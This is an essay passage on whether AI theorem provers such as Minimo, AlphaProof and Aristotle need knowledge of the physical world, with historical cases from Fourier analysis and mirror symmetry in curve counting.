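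Minimo then searches for proofs in Peano, a simpler relative of Lean that lists every legal move at each point in a proof, such as rewriting one side of an equation or starting an argument by induction. The possible sequences of moves form a tree. The model gives each move a probability and estimates whether each position will lead to a proof, and the search spends most of its time on the branches that score best. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess and Go, used the same technique, called Monte Carlo tree search. An untrained model rates all the moves about equally, so Minimo's first searches have little guidance. Each search stops after expanding 1,000 positions, and at first Minimo proves only 10% to 20% of its conjectures.

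Minimo can learn from failed proof searches, which would normally teach it nothing, because it often proves other statements along the way. For example, while trying to prove that 2 + 1 = 0, which is false, it might derive 2 + 1 = 3. It then treats 2 + 1 = 3 as if it had been the goal, removes the steps that didn't contribute, and trains on the rest. Poesia and colleagues call this *hindsight relabelling*. A single search can yield hundreds of new true statements, each with a proof.

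Minimo's conjectures also need to get harder as the model improves. Minimo measures a theorem's difficulty by how unlikely the current model was to choose the moves in the proof. The hardest 10% are labeled "hard", the easiest 50% "trivial", and the rest "easy". The model trains on the statements with their labels, and Minimo then prompts it for more hard ones, which serves the same purpose as a reward. A statement without a proof gets no label, so the model learns to generate conjectures that are hard but provable. The standard for "hard" rises as the model improves, because a theorem that was hard for one version may be trivial for the next.

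Minimo went through this cycle five times, with 200 conjectures each time, and a full run took 8 to 16 hours on one graphics processor. Relabelling was essential. Without it, Minimo ended up proving easy statements, and in arithmetic the conclusion was often 0 = 0, with a few irrelevant assumptions attached.

### What Minimo learned

Poesia and colleagues trained separate copies of Minimo on propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if"), arithmetic, and group theory, which studies operations that can be undone, as subtraction undoes addition. In all three areas, the proofs of its own conjectures grew longer:

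| Area | Average steps, start to end of training | Longest proof, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | 2.75 to 4.21 | 5 to 11 |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 to 3.35 | 4 to 7 |
| Group theory | 2.67 to 5 | 4 to 9 |

Minimo could have improved at its own puzzles without improving at anything people care about, so the researchers also tested it on theorems that people had chosen and that were not in its training. Some were basic laws of logic from Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook *Introduction to Metamathematics*. The others were ten levels of the Natural Number Game, which teaches beginners to use Lean. Minimo's success rate rose on both sets as it trained. Only the last version could prove four of Kleene's laws, including the rule that "A if and only if B" and "B if and only if C" together give "A if and only if C".

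In arithmetic, only the last version proved that S(a) + b = S(a + b). This is the mirror image of an axiom in the earlier proof that 1 + 1 = 2, which was a + S(b) = S(a + b). The theorem means that adding one to the first number adds one to the total. Proving it takes induction on b. The first part covers b = 0:

S(a) + 0 = S(a) = S(a + 0)

The second part assumes that the theorem holds for b and shows that it also holds for the next number, S(b):

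S(a) + S(b) = S(S(a) + b) = S(S(a + b)) = S(a + S(b))

Minimo's proof of the second part took 12 steps, while the researchers' proof took 7. Some of the extra steps only prove that an expression equals itself.

Students meet theorems like these in their first days with a proof checker, but Minimo learned them without any knowledge of physical objects or people, so such knowledge isn't necessary for learning elementary mathematics. People supplied the axioms and the search method, and marked some rules to be used forwards, from what Minimo had already proved, and others backwards, from its goal. These markings are advice about proving things and contain no facts about the world, although people chose the axioms of arithmetic partly because they describe counting well.

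Minimo's results don't show how far this kind of learning could go, because its design limits it in two ways unrelated to a lack of world knowledge. It never adds theorems to its library, so every proof starts from the axioms, and these proofs can be exponentially longer than ones that build on earlier results. Adding theorems would also slow down the program that lists the legal moves.

### Systems that took in more

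AlphaGeometry, a 2024 system from Google DeepMind, also learned without human proofs and went much further than Minimo, though only in geometry. Its developers used the rules of geometry and a specialised solver to generate hundreds of millions of problems with solutions, then trained a language model on them. The solver works out what follows from a figure, and if that doesn't produce a proof, the language model adds a point or line. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for school students.

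AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, covers a wider range of mathematics. According to the 2025 paper in *Nature*, its model learned from text and code before reinforcement learning on formal statements, during which Lean checked its proofs. AlphaProof and a later version of AlphaGeometry together reached the silver-medal standard on the 2024 IMO problems.

Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, built a smaller system of the same type and released its training data. The model started from random parameters and trained first on 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text about mathematics and code. It then trained on 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib, Lean's main library of human proofs, and practised on 96,967 problem statements that software had translated into Lean. It solved 50.8% of the problems in the test portion of MiniF2F, a collection of olympiad and undergraduate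 problems, with up to 16 attempts at each. Kripner and Straka say a model needs this preparation because writing valid and varied steps in Lean is hard in itself. Minimo didn't need it because Peano gave it a list of legal moves.

The company Harmonic built its prover, Aristotle, from a pretrained large language model. *Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) describes how the prover drafts a proof in ordinary language, splits the draft into small lemmas, translates them into Lean and revises them when Lean reports errors. The prover solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, a gold-medal score. Early in training, its developers forced the model to write comments in ordinary language between its formal steps. Later, the reward for finding proofs was enough to keep it writing them, which the developers took as confirmation that informal reasoning helps the formal search. Ordinary language was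 useful to Aristotle, but the model had learned a great deal of it beforehand, and one trained differently might have found another way to plan.

Aristotle has a separate geometry solver based on AlphaGeometry's approach. The solver represents a diagram only as coordinates, much as Chalmers suggested that a thinker without senses could treat a circle as a set of number pairs. From the coordinates, the solver calculates which relations hold in the diagram, such as two triangles being similar, and then tries to prove them. A student does something like this by looking at a drawing.

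| System | Human text | Human problems and proofs | The checker's part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimo | None | None in training | Lists legal moves and checks proofs | Elementary theorems |
| AlphaGeometry | None | None in training | A geometry solver generates the training problems and proofs | 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems |
| NanoProof | 10 billion tokens on mathematics and code | 258,000 proof steps, 96,967 translated problems | Lean tests each step | 50.8% on MiniF2F |
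| AlphaProof | Text and code | Formal statements, many of them translated from human problems | Lean checks proofs for reward | Silver-medal standard in 2024, with AlphaGeometry 2 |
| Aristotle | Whatever its original language model had read | A large set of statements, some with informal proofs | Lean checks steps and reports errors | Five of six IMO problems in 2025 |

### What the strongest provers have read

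The systems trained on more general text proved harder theorems, or at least theorems from more areas of mathematics. Their success does not show whether they needed, or even used, what they had read about the world. A general language model is trained on physics lessons, recipes and arguments about football as well as mathematics, and even a collection of purely mathematical web pages contains problems about trains and apples. A formal proof does not show which parts of this text helped the model produce it.

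Comparing these systems doesn't show whether knowledge of the world helps, because they differ in too many ways. BFS-Prover, which starts from a general language model, solves about 73% of the MiniF2F test problems, well ahead of NanoProof. But Kripner and Straka estimate that training the original language model alone took about a thousand times as much computation as NanoProof used in total. BFS-Prover's advantage might come from facts about the world, more mathematics in the training text, practice at following long arguments, or more computation.

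A fair test would train two identical models with the same amount of computation, one on ordinary text and the other only on material that a program generated from formal rules. Both would then train with the same proof checker. Nobody seems to have done this at the scale of the best provers, but several smaller experiments have tested parts of it.

### Abstract training before ordinary text

One approach is to train a model on meaningless but orderly data before it reads any human writing. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick et al., 2026) used sequences that short programs can generate and that contain no facts about the world. Depending on the sequence, the model had to close brackets in the right order, sort a list, remove duplicates, or merge two lists.

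Another task used a *cellular automaton*, a row of cells that all change at once according to a fixed rule. Given one row, the model had to predict the next. The rule was Rule 110, under which a 0 copies the cell to its right, and a 1 stays a 1 unless both of its neighbours are 1s. With zeros beyond both ends, 00110 becomes 01110 and then 11010.

Small two-layer models were then trained on simple tasks. Practice with brackets raised their accuracy from about 10% to 98% at retrieving an item from a long list. Practice with Rule 110 raised their accuracy from 76.4% to 91% at adding ten-digit numbers written with the last digit first. This may be because carrying, like Rule 110, depends on passing information from one position to the next. The benefits depended on the kind of practice, and practice at removing duplicates lowered accuracy on the same kind of addition to 44.6%.

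Jiang and colleagues tested simpler explanations for the benefit. It disappeared when they shuffled the symbols within each practice sequence, which kept the same symbols but destroyed their order. It also largely disappeared when they shuffled the trained parameters within each layer, so the models had learned something from the patterns themselves beyond a convenient size for their parameters.

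The benefits carried over to human text, in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, after a warm-up of about two million abstract tokens, a model needed only 55% of the usual text to match the usual performance on general web text. The figure was 67% for code and, after a warm-up of about ten million tokens, 86% for a set of school-style mathematics questions. Mathematics benefited least, although one might have expected abstract practice to help it most. This may be because programs had also generated those questions, so they already provided much of the same training.

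Formal derivations are closer to mathematical proof than brackets are. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a model with 254 million parameters to supply the next step in derivations built from 247 patterns of inference, such as concluding Q from P and "if P then Q". After about 2.5 billion tokens of derivations, they trained it on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. It averaged 87.4% on 17 language tasks, compared with 77.3% for a model trained only on the web text. Models first trained on brackets scored 80.3%, and those first trained on list-processing tasks scored 76.8%.

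Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one model with a warm-up reached 80%, which may have favoured those models. The models also differed much less at predicting ordinary text, where the warm-up on logic improved perplexity, the standard measure, by only about 1%. The tasks tested language skills such as word forms and reading comprehension, so the results show that formal logic can help with language, but not whether it helps with mathematics.

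In *Reasoning Core*, Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2026) mixed abstract problems into ordinary training text instead of training models on the problems first. Programs generated the problems, which covered planning, logic, grammars, equations, and cause and effect, and separate solvers checked the answers. Models with fewer than 100 million parameters got better at predicting the correct answers to a set of reasoning problems, including mathematical ones, and slightly better at predicting ordinary text. The best results came from adding half as much abstract material as there was text. The models given abstract problems trained on more material in total than those without them, so part of the gain may have come from the extra training.

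In all three projects, a model learned something useful from data that contained no facts about the world. This makes it more plausible that a prover could acquire some of its general skills the same way. But in the main comparisons, the researchers then trained the models on human text and measured how much the earlier abstract data helped. Finding out whether a prover needs human text would require training one without it.

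### Removing memorised facts

Another approach is to train a model on everything and then try to remove the facts. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did something like this to a language model with 7 billion parameters in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. Their method relies on *curvature*, which measures how sharply a model's errors increase when its parameters change slightly in a particular direction. A memorised passage depends heavily on its own combination of parameters, but most other passages hardly use that combination, so its curvature is low when averaged over a large sample of text. Combinations that many passages share have higher average curvature. The researchers kept those and removed the rest from some of the model's layers.

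The edited model recited far less of its training text from memory, and it got worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic. But it could still answer factual questions when the prompt contained the information, and its logical reasoning stayed about as good, even improving on some tests. This suggests that a trained model can reason without much of its store of facts, which is relevant to whether a system can do mathematics without world knowledge. It is weaker evidence that a model could learn to reason without those facts, because this one learned while reading text full of them.

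Merullo and colleagues explain the damage to arithmetic by suggesting that arithmetic and factual recall both use combinations of parameters that do little else, whether or not the model has memorised the particular sum or fact. Damage to these parameters could therefore impair both abilities even if arithmetic doesn't depend on facts about the world. It is still surprising that arithmetic is grouped with factual recall, because in the mathematicians whom Amalric and Dehaene scanned, calculation shared brain areas with advanced mathematics and not with general knowledge.

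### Choosing what to prove

A chess program always starts from the same position and the rules determine who has won, but Poesia and colleagues point out that the rules of mathematics don't determine which statement to work on. Mathematicians set their own goals, and a system that learns from rules alone also needs a source of goals.

There are far too many true statements for a system to prove them all and sort them later. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) gives a deliberately trivial example, in which a system joins every pair of theorems with "and", then does the same to the results. Ten theorems yield roughly 100 provable statements after one round, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three, but nobody would want to read them.

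Minimo's rule was to look for statements that were hard but provable, and it made its theorems harder mostly by making them longer. In group theory, its early conjectures included e = e, where e is the element that leaves everything unchanged, as 0 does in addition. By the end, the conjecture with the longest proof was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). The proof takes nine steps, but the statement is only a complicated way of writing e = e.

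Other *self-play* systems, which generate their own problems and learn by solving them, have run into similar trouble. STP, a 2025 system that starts from a trained language model, uses one model to write theorems and another to prove them. Its developers added filters to remove inelegant statements. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) explain mathematically why a growing number of theorems is not enough. They treat theorems as points in a network, linking two theorems if any prover of a given type would do about equally well on both. If the network is well connected and certain other assumptions hold, even a system that moves randomly between neighbouring theorems can exponentially increase the number it can prove, but those theorems might all be increasingly complicated sums.

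They propose also counting the theorems within a few links of the ones a prover already knows. Suppose two provers can each prove six theorems, but one prover's are all close together while the other's are spread over two areas. The second prover can reach more new theorems in a few steps. Chen and Li's method of choosing conjectures favours this kind of variety. It should keep a system from getting stuck on endless sums, though a varied collection of theorems can still be dull.

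Barkeshli and colleagues look for a measure of interest that depends only on mathematics. One of their suggestions is to divide the length of a theorem's shortest proof by the length of its statement:

efficiency = length of shortest proof ÷ length of statement

Fermat's Last Theorem would score very highly, since its statement fits on one line and its known proof is very long. Minimo's theorem about e would score badly. But a short statement giving the trillionth decimal digit of π could also score highly, because the only way to prove it may be a very long calculation, even though hardly anyone would care about the result.

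A related idea is to judge a definition or theorem by how much it shortens the rest of mathematics. This handles the digit of π better, because knowing the digit doesn't make other mathematics shorter. Suppose a collection of proofs takes 1,000 symbols to write out. If a new definition takes 20 symbols and shortens the proofs to 700, it saves 280 symbols. Savings in real mathematics can be far larger. The longest proof in Mathlib takes about 600 lines, but it would take about 10¹⁰⁴ without definitions and earlier theorems. A program can calculate such savings without knowing anything about people or the physical world, at least for a fixed collection of proofs and a fixed way of rewriting them.

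Barkeshli and colleagues also suggest giving a system a wide range of mathematical problems, such as randomly chosen equations that it must solve in whole numbers or prove unsolvable. The system would earn rewards for solving them and might develop useful theory in the process. People would still choose the type of problem, but they could convey that choice in one message, and the system would need no experience of the world.

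They admit that nobody knows what an autonomous mathematician should try to maximise, and that these measures might not identify the mathematics people value. In that case, they suggest, mathematics may be more like art or engineering, shaped by human biology and life in a physical world. An AI would then have to understand people before it could discover mathematics, and to understand them fully it would have to "be raised in our rich 3+1-dimensional physical world", meaning three dimensions of space and one of time. This doesn't quite follow, because they also say that people could give the AI problems from their own experience. A mathematician can work on an equation from fluid dynamics without having seen water. At most, the argument shows that someone with experience of the world may have to help choose the problems.

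They propose ten criteria for judging autonomous discovery. For example, a system should produce proofs that others can verify, recognise which of its theorems are new, pick out a few interesting ones and explain why, and keep making discoveries for as long as it runs. They had three leading language models grade several existing systems. All three graded Minimo as proposing and proving theorems but failing to invent new definitions.

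### Whether a language model can discover zero

Minimo's axioms included zero. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested whether a language model could work out how zero behaves on its own. They trained models on 10,000 sums such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10, which used only the digits 1 to 9 on the left. The symbol 0 appeared only as the last digit of answers such as 10 and 20. The test included problems like 3 − 3 = 0 and 2 + 6 + 0 = 8. Babylonian mathematicians similarly had a mark for an empty place in a written number, but zero became a number in its own right only much later. The Indian mathematician Brahmagupta defined it formally in 628 AD.

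None of the models succeeded. The main ones had up to 124 million parameters and followed the design of GPT-2. Two models with a billion parameters, trained on far more text, also failed when they had to learn the sums with unfamiliar symbols. All the models were small by current standards and had to answer without writing out any working, so the result may not apply to systems that reason at length before answering.

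Part of the models' difficulty with 0 seems to have come from its position at the end of the range of digits rather than from the idea of nothing. When Zeng and colleagues held back other digits instead, the models did best with those in the middle of the range and worst with 0 and 9. In base 8, where the digits stop at 7, they did worst with 0 and 7. The models seem to have filled gaps between familiar numbers more easily than they extended the range at either end.

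A few examples made a large difference. When 64 of the 10,000 problems contained zero, a model that had first read ordinary English got more than 60% of the test right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. The researchers had removed mathematical symbols from the English text, along with digits except in common dates and times. But number words and words like "nothing" remained, so the model may have picked up something about zero beforehand. A model that had read no English could also learn about zero, but it needed about twice as many examples to do equally well.

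## What physics has supplied to the search for proofs

A proof checker can test a finished proof quickly, but finding the proof requires choosing the right step many times in a row. If a prover can make 10 moves at each point and the proof takes 30 moves, there are 10³⁰ sequences to try. A computer that tried a billion sequences a second would need about 30 trillion years. If good hints cut the choice to two moves each time, only about a billion sequences would remain, and the same computer could try them all in about a second.

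Many of the hints mathematicians have used came from physics. If physics was the only possible source of those hints, a system that knew nothing about the physical world might follow every rule correctly and still never get far beyond elementary theorems.

### The argument that mathematics needs nature

Jutla and Sharma (2026), in *Why Pure Reasoning is Not Enough*, argue that mathematicians depend on nature for their most important ideas. Their argument has four steps:

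- Deduction from axioms is far too slow to be a way of discovering new mathematics.
- Mathematicians make rapid progress anyway, so they must be doing something else. They recognise patterns that they have met in other fields.
- Nature is the richest store of such patterns, because physical processes and billions of years of evolution have already solved a great many problems.
- A machine as creative as human mathematicians would therefore need a vast store of patterns too.

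The evidence for the first step comes from the theory of computation. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Turing showed that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement of first-order logic (the logic of "every" and "some"), whether it is valid. Weaker logics do have such procedures, but these can be very slow. Propositional logic, for example, has only letters joined by words such as "and" and "if". One of its laws is that if P implies Q and Q implies R, then P implies R. You can check this law by trying every way of making the three letters true or false, which takes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cases. With 300 letters there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases, and no known method avoids this sort of growth in the worst case.

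Jutla and Sharma's most extreme example is S1S, a logic for talking about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. It can express, for example, that every non-empty set of whole numbers has a least member. A program can decide any statement in S1S by turning it into an automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of states. But each switch between "every set" and "some set" in the statement can require a new automaton whose states are collections of the old one's states. If n states become 2ⁿ each time, an automaton with 3 states grows to 8, then 256, then about 10⁷⁷.

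These are worst cases, and the problems people care about are often much easier. Programs routinely settle propositional problems with many thousands of letters. Jutla and Sharma also claim too much when they write that patterns from nature get around undecidability. The result of Church and Turing covers every mechanical procedure, including one with a large stock of patterns, and nobody has shown that a person with good physical intuition can do better. The main obstacle to finding proofs is time rather than undecidability, since the blind search that Turing described will eventually find any proof that exists. So the first step shows that a prover needs guidance, but not where the guidance has to come from.

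### The vibrating string and Fourier's heat

Jutla and Sharma's main historical case begins in 1747, when the French mathematician Jean d'Alembert derived an equation for the motion of a plucked string. He found that a string released from rest moves as two waves travelling in opposite directions, each with the string's starting shape at half the height.

Daniel Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician and physicist, gave a different description in 1753. A musical string sounds a main note along with higher, fainter overtones. Each of these corresponds to a vibration shaped like a sine wave, with one, two, three or more arches along the string. Bernoulli claimed that every starting shape is a sum of such waves. If L is the length of the string, the height y at position x is

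y = a₁ sin(πx/L) + a₂ sin(2πx/L) + a₃ sin(3πx/L) + …

This looks wrong, because a string plucked in the middle forms a triangle with a sharp corner, and sine waves have no corners. But for a triangle of height 1, the sum is

y = (8/π²) [sin(πx/L) − (1/9) sin(3πx/L) + (1/25) sin(5πx/L) − …]

At the corner, the first wave reaches a height of 0.81. The first two add up to 0.90 and the first three to 0.93, and adding more waves brings the total as close to 1 as you like.

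Leonhard Euler and Joseph-Louis Lagrange, two of the century's leading mathematicians, rejected Bernoulli's claim. Euler argued against d'Alembert that a string could start in any shape one might draw, but he doubted that sine waves could add up to all of them. Jutla and Sharma, who acknowledge using AI models for historical references, mistakenly write that Euler, like d'Alembert, accepted only starting shapes given by a single formula. This error doesn't weaken their case much, since Euler was also thinking about what real strings can do.

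Joseph Fourier arrived at the same kind of sum in 1807 by studying heat. According to the heat equation, the temperature at each point of a thin rod whose ends stay at zero degrees changes in proportion to how sharply the temperature curve bends there. If the curve is a sine wave with n arches, it keeps its shape and fades at n² times the rate of the wave with one arch. You can therefore predict how the rod cools by splitting the starting temperature into sine waves, letting each one fade at its own rate, and adding them up again.

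Fourier also had a rule for how much of each wave to use, which Bernoulli did not. If you multiply two different waves from this family together and add up the product along the whole rod, you get zero. Multiplying the starting temperature f(x) by one wave and adding up the result therefore picks out that wave's share:

aₙ = (2/L) ∫₀ᴸ f(x) sin(nπx/L) dx

Fourier claimed that this worked for any starting temperature, even one with sudden jumps. Lagrange objected again, but the heat equation agreed with experiments, and mathematicians spent the next hundred years working out why the method worked. In 1829 Dirichlet gave the first conditions under which the sums converge. Riemann developed his definition of the integral in 1854 to cover more functions, and Cantor's work on these sums led him to set theory. Jutla and Sharma are right that physics pushed mathematicians towards ideas they had resisted.

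Fourier's claim was false if taken literally, but physics did not settle this. In the 1870s, Paul du Bois-Reymond constructed a continuous function whose Fourier series fails to converge at a point. Nobody could have learned this by heating a rod, because heat smooths out such fine detail at once. Experiments gave mathematicians a good reason to look for a theorem, but the mathematicians had to work out its statement themselves.

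Fourier also took part of his method from earlier mathematics. He assumed that each solution was a function of position multiplied by a function of time, and Jutla and Sharma note that this technique came from the work on strings. Although the technique arose from a physical problem, Fourier could learn it by reading.

### Counting curves on the quintic threefold

In a more recent case, physicists predicted exact numbers that mathematicians could check. A *quintic threefold* is the set of solutions to an equation of degree five in five unknowns, such as

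x₀⁵ + x₁⁵ + x₂⁵ + x₃⁵ + x₄⁵ = 0

The unknowns are complex numbers, and only the ratios between them matter, so the solutions form a shape with three complex dimensions, or six ordinary ones. Geometers wanted to know how many *rational curves* it contains, meaning curves that polynomials in one parameter can trace out. Lines have degree 1, conics such as circles and ellipses have degree 2, and cubics have degree 3.

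Counting the unknowns shows why the answer should be finite. Five formulas of degree d have 5(d + 1) coefficients. Rescaling the formulas or changing the parameter doesn't change the curve, and this accounts for four of the unknowns, leaving 5d + 1. Substituting the formulas into the quintic equation gives an expression of degree 5d, and all 5d + 1 of its coefficients have to be zero. For a line, where d = 1, that means six conditions on six unknowns. This count is only a rough guide. The quintic defined by the simple equation above contains infinitely many lines, although a typical quintic does not.

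Hermann Schubert found in the nineteenth century that a typical quintic threefold contains 2,875 lines. Sheldon Katz proved in 1986 that it contains 609,250 conics, according to *Introduction to Classical Mirror Symmetry* (Cox, 2020), but cubics were much harder to count.

String theorists had their own reason to study these shapes. Their theory treats particles as tiny vibrating strings and needs ten dimensions. Four are the familiar ones of space and time, and the other six have to be curled up too small to see. A quintic threefold is one possible shape for those six. Two numbers that describe the shape determine how many families and "antifamilies" of particles there are, and for the quintic these numbers are 1 and 101. The physics stays the same if the two numbers swap places, so physicists guessed that there should be a second shape, which they called the *mirror* of the first, with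 the numbers 101 and 1. In SMRI's *Oxford University mathematicians Xenia de la Ossa and Philip Candelas in conversation* (2024), an interview for a mathematical institute in Sydney, Candelas says that this argument was weak but its conclusion turned out to be true.

If a shape and its mirror produce the same physics, then a quantity that is hard to calculate on one may be easy to calculate on the other. On the quintic, the strength of a certain interaction depends on all the rational curves, because strings can wrap around them. On the mirror, the same quantity comes from integrals of a well-understood kind. In 1991, Candelas, de la Ossa, Paul Green and Linda Parkes did the calculation on the mirror and got a series that begins

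5 + 2,875q + 4,876,875q² + 8,564,575,000q³ + …

The coefficient of q is the number of lines. The others need some unpacking, because a string can wrap around the same curve more than once. A line with a string wrapped twice around it adds to the coefficient of q², along with the conics, each of which counts 2³ = 8 times. The number of conics is therefore (4,876,875 − 2,875) ÷ 8 = 609,250, exactly what Katz had proved. The next coefficients work in the same way:

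| Degree | Coefficient | Subtract for curves of lower degree | Divide by | Number of curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,875 | 0 | 1 | 2,875 |
| 2 | 4,876,875 | 2,875 | 8 | 609,250 |
| 3 | 8,564,575,000 | 2,875 | 27 | 317,206,375 |
| 4 | 15,517,926,796,875 | 4,876,875 | 64 | 242,467,530,000 |

Two Norwegian mathematicians, Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme, had meanwhile written computer programs to count the cubics by established methods. They got 2,682,549,425, more than eight times the physicists' figure. Candelas recalls that geometers sided with Ellingsrud and Strømme, whose method they understood, while physicists sided with the string theorists. Then Ellingsrud and Strømme found an elementary mistake in one of their programs. When they corrected it, they got the physicists' figure, 317,206,375, and an email went round announcing that physics had won. Candelas remembers the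 dispute lasting a year. But Manin (2014), in *Forgotten Motives*, quotes an account by the physicist Brian Greene, who puts the email about a month after the two groups announced their figures at a meeting in Berkeley.

The mathematicians' method was sound, but their program contained a mistake. The string theorists had the right number without a proof of it. Each group's work provided an independent check on the other's, and without the string theorists' figure, the mistake might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

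### What the physics contributed, and what it did not

Physicists supplied the idea of pairing two very different shapes, and they worked out which hard-to-calculate quantity on one matches which easy-to-calculate quantity on the other. Geometers had no reason to expect the pairing or the match. Candelas says that a model of the physical world let physicists see things that nobody in algebraic geometry had appreciated.

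Other parts of the prediction had less to do with physics. Morrison (1992), in *Mirror Symmetry and Rational Curves on Quintic Threefolds*, explains that the rule for unpacking the coefficients could not yet be derived from string theory because the calculation was too hard. The physicists had assumed part of the rule. They trusted it largely because the answers kept coming out as whole numbers, even though each step divides by a cube. Random whole numbers in place of the coefficients for degrees 2 to 10 would pass all nine divisibility tests about once in 5 × 10¹⁹ tries. This is strong evidence of a hidden pattern, but it comes from arithmetic rather than experiment.

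None of this rested on a laboratory result. Rickles (2010), in *Mirror Symmetry and Other Miracles in Superstring Theory*, notes that string theory has no direct experimental support, and argues that its success in mathematics is a reason to take it seriously as physics. String theory did grow out of well-tested theories, including quantum theory and relativity. But if physicists conclude that the world contains no strings, the number of cubics will still be 317,206,375. The hint therefore came from a theory that may not describe the world, which makes it an odd example of mathematics depending on knowledge of the world.

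Much also remained to be proved. The physicists relied on path integrals, which add up contributions from infinitely many possible histories. Katz and Cox point out that path integrals were not rigorous mathematics, though they led to predictions far beyond what geometers could prove. Morrison showed that the simplest mathematical version of mirror symmetry was false, because some shapes would need a mirror that cannot exist. In 1994, Maxim Kontsevich precisely defined the quantity to be counted. His *Homological Algebra of Mirror Symmetry* explains that string theorists count maps from a sphere-like curve into the threefold, not just curves, so a line contributes more than once.

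Alexander Givental published a proof of the predictions in 1996, and Bong Lian, Kefeng Liu and Shing-Tung Yau published another in 1997. Lian and Liu argue in *On the Mirror Conjecture* that Givental's paper had serious gaps that later papers filled, but they are parties to the dispute. Physicists are still ahead on harder versions of the problem. Their methods have predicted counts for curves with up to 64 holes, according to the University of Illinois (2024), and mathematicians often need quite different tools to confirm them. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes another recent proof in algebraic geometry that string theory inspired.

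### Whether mathematics goes stale without physics

The mathematician John von Neumann thought that mathematics needed to keep returning to the physical world. In *The Mathematician* (1947), he points out that geometry and calculus both began as empirical sciences. Kepler's early attempts at integration dealt with the volume of kegs, and Newton developed calculus together with mechanics. For more than 150 years, mathematicians had only a loose, half-physical version of calculus, yet they did some of their best work with it.

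Von Neumann warned that a subject far from its empirical source may split into "a multitude of insignificant branches" and become a mass of details. He thought the only remedy was to bring in ideas from experience again. Minimo's later theorems, long ways of writing e = e, look like an extreme case of what he feared. But von Neumann also wrote that a subject can avoid this decline if related subjects have closer ties to experience, or if the people working on it have exceptionally good taste. He gave no examples of a subject that had degenerated, because he thought they would be too technical for his audience.

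He also gave examples of mathematics that developed independently of physics. Mathematicians developed group theory and differential geometry as abstract subjects, and physicists found uses for them only after a decade in one case and a century in the other. An essay in Inference makes the same point about general relativity, for which Einstein used tools that Bernhard Riemann had developed sixty years earlier. According to von Neumann, modern set theory has hardly any connection with the physical world.

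Greek mathematicians studied the ellipse nearly two thousand years before Kepler found that planets move along ellipses. Jutla and Sharma reply that nobody connected ellipses with planetary orbits until Kepler had accurate observations of Mars, which differed from his best circular model by eight minutes of arc. That shows that astronomers need observations, but not that the Greeks needed planets to study ellipses.

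Jutla and Sharma say that non-Euclidean geometry also had a physical source, because it came from attempts to prove one of Euclid's axioms, and those axioms idealise physical space. They even trace mechanical gears, which have no obvious model in nature, to rolling logs, levers and the movements of animals. They describe their thesis as falsifiable, but if connections this loose count as physical sources, it is hard to imagine an idea that would falsify it.

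They treat set theory as a warning, arguing that its founders cut it off from physical intuition and got paradoxes, followed by results that hardly anyone outside the field uses. But when Russell found his paradox in 1901, set theory was still informal and relied heavily on intuitions about collections. Ernst Zermelo published his axioms in 1908, partly to keep such paradoxes out. A lack of uses in science also doesn't show that set theorists have failed to discover any mathematics.

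The Russian mathematician Vladimir Arnold went further than von Neumann, writing in *On teaching mathematics* (1998) that mathematics is "the part of physics where experiments are cheap". One of his examples is that the three altitudes of a triangle (the lines from each corner at right angles to the opposite side) always meet at one point. Arnold considered this an experimental fact, like the roundness of the Earth, but much less expensive to discover.

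The experiment needs no physical triangle. If the corners are at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (1, 3), the altitudes are the lines x = 1, y = x and y = (4 − x)/3, which all pass through (1, 1). A system without senses could repeat this calculation for a million triangles and conjecture the theorem from the results. If experiments like this are physics, such a system can do physics too, so Arnold's claim doesn't show that it can't do mathematics. Arnold's description also doesn't fit every kind of mathematics. The logician Harvey Friedman, commenting on the essay, found it hard to see the foundations of mathematics as a part of physics.

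Measuring a million triangles would not prove a theorem about all triangles. The source of an idea is separate from its justification, though the two can overlap for a while. From 1991 until the first proofs, string theory was part of the reason to believe that a general quintic threefold contains 317,206,375 rational cubic curves. Once a complete proof exists, people can accept the result without believing anything about strings.

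### Whether the hints could have come from elsewhere

Even if physics supplied most of the great ideas in the history of mathematics, it may not have been the only possible source. History alone can't settle this, because every human mathematician has had a physical world to draw on.

Mirror symmetry turned out to have a source in pure mathematics. According to *Adventures in algebraic geometry* (2024), Victor Batyrev realised in 1992 that the quintic example rests on *reflexive polytopes*. These are solids with flat sides and corners at whole-number points, and they come in pairs. In two dimensions, the square with corners (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) is the partner of the diamond with corners (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). One polytope can be used to build a shape of the kind string theorists use, and its partner to build the mirror of that shape. Candelas recalls that nobody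 understood Batyrev's talk to the physicists at CERN, but Candelas and de la Ossa now use the polytopes all the time.

Batyrev's work shows that geometers could have discovered mirror symmetry on their own, though not that they would have, since he already knew what the physicists had found. They might also have noticed it by calculating examples. When Candelas and two of his students calculated the pairs of numbers for about 6,000 types of shape, the plot was almost perfectly symmetrical. A program with no knowledge of physics could make the same plot, though it would need some reason to plot these numbers.

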